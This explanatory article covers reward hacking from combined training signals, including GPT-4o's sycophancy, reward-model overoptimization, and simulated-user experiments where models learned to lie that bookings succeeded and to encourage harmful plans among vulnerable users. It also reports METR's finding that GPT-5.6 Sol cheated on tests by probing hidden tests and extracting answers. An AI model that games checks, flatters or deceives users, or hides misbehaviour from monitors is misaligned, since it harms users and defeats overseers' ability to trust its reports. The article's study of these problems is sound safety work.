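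A weighted sum can teach the wrong behaviour when it gives too much weight to a signal that favours the worse answer. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.8 higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and the ratings have a weight of 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.18. If both weights are 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.10, even though the primary signal still ranks the two answers correctly.

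OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial was likely to favour the same agreeable answers as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users and later called this the wrong decision.

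The release was complete on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither explanation is based on a published experiment that separates the ratings reward from the other changes, and OpenAI describes its account as an early assessment.

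### Why the errors have to differ

A second signal can protect against reward hacking only where it disagrees with the first signal's mistakes. Suppose a check and a reward model each approve 10% of wrong answers, and an answer earns a reward only if both approve it. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of wrong answers that earn a reward is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

Training also gives the language model many chances to find these answers. The last column shows the probability that at least one of 20 wrong answers earns a reward.

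| Signals | Wrong answers rewarded | At least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 10% | 88% |
| Two with independent errors (ρ = 0) | 1% | 18% |
| Two with partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) | 5.5% | 68% |
| Two with identical errors (ρ = 1) | 10% | 88% |

Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so even independent errors only delay the problem if training continues long enough. Signals with different errors can also still teach the wrong behaviour when combined. In the GPT-4o example, the primary signal and users' ratings scored flattery differently, but the ratings outweighed the primary signal in the weighted sum.

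### How far training can push a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training keeps pushing for higher scores from a reward model. Instead of collecting new human judgements, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels. They then selected answers that scored well on a proxy, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

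One way to use a proxy is to generate n answers and keep the one it scores highest. For this method, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, roughly what the best of six would achieve. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with ln d in place of the second d.

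Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The drift penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given number of comparisons can safely take a model. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

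√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Both limits arise from choosing the best of many random options. Staying close to the original model restricts how selective the choice can be, and having few comparisons restricts the information available for making it. A designer should therefore let the divergence from the original model, K, grow with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles ln M, which justifies about twice the divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

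The researchers tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it fitted the results closely. This study, like the one from 2022, used a model's scores as the truth. Both therefore measure how a proxy departs from its teacher model, and neither could detect errors in the teacher's scores.

### Five reward models with the same weakness

Designers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with real human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, which also changed the sample of text each one saw. They then trained five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds.

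All 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on familiar data, but when choosing the best of 16 new answers, two models from different initial training runs disagreed more than half the time. This disagreement made combining the models useful. In a summarisation task, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging five models from one initial run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different initial runs raised it to 90%.

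Averaging the reward models' scores left some errors in place because all the models made them. When the researchers trained an assistant on the average score, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Rewarding summaries for quality doubled their length, while rewarding them for factual accuracy made them shorter and led them to omit numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer opportunities for error.

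One scoring rule in the study subtracted the standard deviation of the five scores, so disagreement lowered the reward. This can't help if all five models give a needless list a score of 2, because the standard deviation is then zero and the rule subtracts nothing. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move answers so far from the original data that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

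The results also depended on the evaluator. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the results more favourably than PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those preferences. PaLM 2's judgements showed more cases in which further training made the answers worse. *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews later work on ensembles, notes that improving a single reward model can leave its systematic biases in place.

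A programmed check and a reward model are more likely to make different mistakes, but they can still miss the same error. If a program tests only the final number and a reviewer reads only the final paragraph, neither will catch an invented intermediate step.

### Avoiding steep gains in reward

A drift penalty can hold back improvements as well as reward hacking. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead penalised steep increases in reward. They assumed that similar answers have similar true quality, so if a reward model gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Such errors are likely at steep peaks in the reward.

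Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how quickly the average reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters. The penalty is γ times the square of the gradient. If γ is 0.1, a gentle rise in reward with a gradient of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.025, while a sharp rise with a gradient of 3 incurs a penalty of 0.9. The model can still move far from where it started if the reward rises gently.

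The researchers tried this with three kinds of reward: a reward model trained on preferences, a rule that checked answers to school mathematics problems, and a language model that judged answers to the same problems. The table shows the share of comparisons won for the first and accuracy for the other two.

| Training | Preference reward model (3 billion parameters) | Rule (1.5 billion parameters) | Language-model judge (1.5 billion parameters) |
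|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| Drift penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The judge had the correct answer to each problem, yet training against it without a penalty almost eliminated the model's accuracy. In a test on a smaller model, the answers filled with brackets and formatting tags, which caused the judge to score them too highly.

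A combined signal can teach the wrong priorities even when both of its parts are correct. In one experiment, a rule-based reward added points for the right answer to points for the right format. Neither part was easy to cheat, but without regularisation a 0.5-billion-parameter model focused too much on the format and ended at 52.1% accuracy. With gradient regularisation, the model followed the format slightly less well but reached 56.2% accuracy.

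Something similar happened within a single reward. On harder mathematics problems, a model trained without regularisation kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, while its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

The evidence on human preferences is less direct than the first column suggests. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the test couldn't detect flaws in those preferences. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour a reward that is wrong across a wide range of responses. For example, if people consistently prefer confident answers, the reward may rise gradually as answers become more confident. The penalty would then do little to stop the model from becoming overconfident.

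### Learning which users to influence

User ratings create another problem, because a model can raise its score by influencing the rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose earlier safety training kept it from behaving harmfully in almost all of the test situations.

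In one setting, users asked the model to book tickets, but its booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as taking drugs and rewarded the model for supporting it, so the model learned to encourage them. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this training.

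The researchers then had only 2% of users in the second setting give such ratings. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Giving harmful answers only to vulnerable users earns the highest reward even when few users are vulnerable. Suppose 98% of users rate a responsible answer 1 and a harmful one 0, while the other 2%, the vulnerable users, do the opposite. Giving everyone responsible answers earns an average of 0.98, giving everyone harmful answers earns 0.02, and matching the answer to the user earns 1. Targeting vulnerable users therefore raises the average by only 0.02, which a developer watching overall satisfaction would hardly notice.

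Adding a second source of judgement helped only in part. The researchers mixed in safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could have given developers false confidence. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones from training. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The simulated users didn't mark this down, and the reviewing model often failed to recognise it.

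The main weakness of this work is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic, and they didn't test real people because of cost and ethical problems. They point to a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made language models better at misleading human evaluators on factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, but not the finding that models learned to target the 2% of users who were vulnerable.

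Later evidence from real users is consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better answers. The result shows that user ratings could reward such behaviour, but not that a model learned it from them.

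Developers still use user ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that predicts whether an answer will receive a "love" reaction and combines this prediction with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The paper reports more love reactions while preserving the other goals. Using other rewards as protection failed in GPT-4o, however. The method depends on those rewards keeping enough influence, and an average over all users could still hide harm to a few. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that most attempts to train models not to manipulate have had mixed success. For instance, rewarding true statements can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect.

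### When a model games the check

Checkable rewards remove the person whom a model could influence, but a model can still exploit the program that checks its work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

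GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

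| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The test measured behaviour after training, so it doesn't show which reward taught the model to cheat. But if a program that scored the model during training accepted the same exploits, it would reinforce them. A person could correct this by reading how the model reached its answer, but someone who saw only that the tests had passed would reward the exploits too.

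If training penalises every cheat that a monitor detects, the model may learn to avoid detection rather than to stop cheating. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI doesn't train against the reasoning its models write before answering, which reduces the pressure on them to conceal their intentions. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it.

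### Keeping the signals apart

OpenAI has also tested a way to use two rewards without adding them together. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that gives its usual answer and then, when asked, writes a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. The answer receives the usual mixture of rewards. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score does not affect the answer's reward.

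Suppose a model has cheated on a test and received a reward of 1 for its answer. Admitting this earns it another 1, while denying it earns 0.5 on average because the judge misses half of all lies. If the admission doesn't affect the reward for the answer, the model gets a total of 2 for honesty and 1.5 for lying. If admitting the cheating cancelled that reward, the model would get only 1 for honesty and would do better by lying.

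OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all test cases, so the share of violations it confessed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 91% if the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 78% if it did so in a fifth of them.

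In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which seemed to improve but were getting worse according to a stronger evaluator. Its confessions became more accurate, even though the judge was just as easy to fool about those. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to write than a convincing false one.

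That explanation may not hold for more capable models, which might write convincing lies more easily. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data. Most missed confessions happened because the model hadn't detected its mistake, and a reward for honesty can't make a model report an error it hasn't detected. Confessions inform developers about misbehaviour but don't prevent it. If developers used a confession to lower the answer's reward, they would bring back the incentive to lie.

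### Finding out which signal is at fault

Developers can look for these problems by recording each signal separately during training, as well as the total. Ackermann and colleagues could see that their model was concentrating on format because they tracked format and accuracy separately. Breaking down each measure by user type and task difficulty also helps, because an average can hide a targeted minority of users or a decline on hard questions.

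Removing one signal at a time from the full combination can reveal problems that testing each signal alone would miss. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.25 higher than a flattering one, and three added signals each reduce that lead by 0.1. Each signal passes when tested separately because the candid answer still leads by 0.15. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.05. Removing any one of them puts the candid answer back ahead, so developers would know that the combination is the problem.

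Such a test has to start from a model that has never learned from the signal. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI used a reward that accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses. Training also spread the habit to other personalities. *Where the goblins came from* says OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees noticed the same habit when they tested it.

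The final evaluation should use a measure that played no part in training. Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison with PaLM 2 shows that another reward model fitted to the same preferences is a poor choice. User ratings are also a poor choice if the model has trained on them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) provides an alternative for manipulation. Its experiments in the UK, the US and India measured how often the model used manipulative techniques, and how participants' beliefs and behaviour changed after conversations about public policy, finance and health. Such a measure becomes less independent each time developers use it to choose between versions of a model, because they will tend to keep versions that exploit its mistakes.
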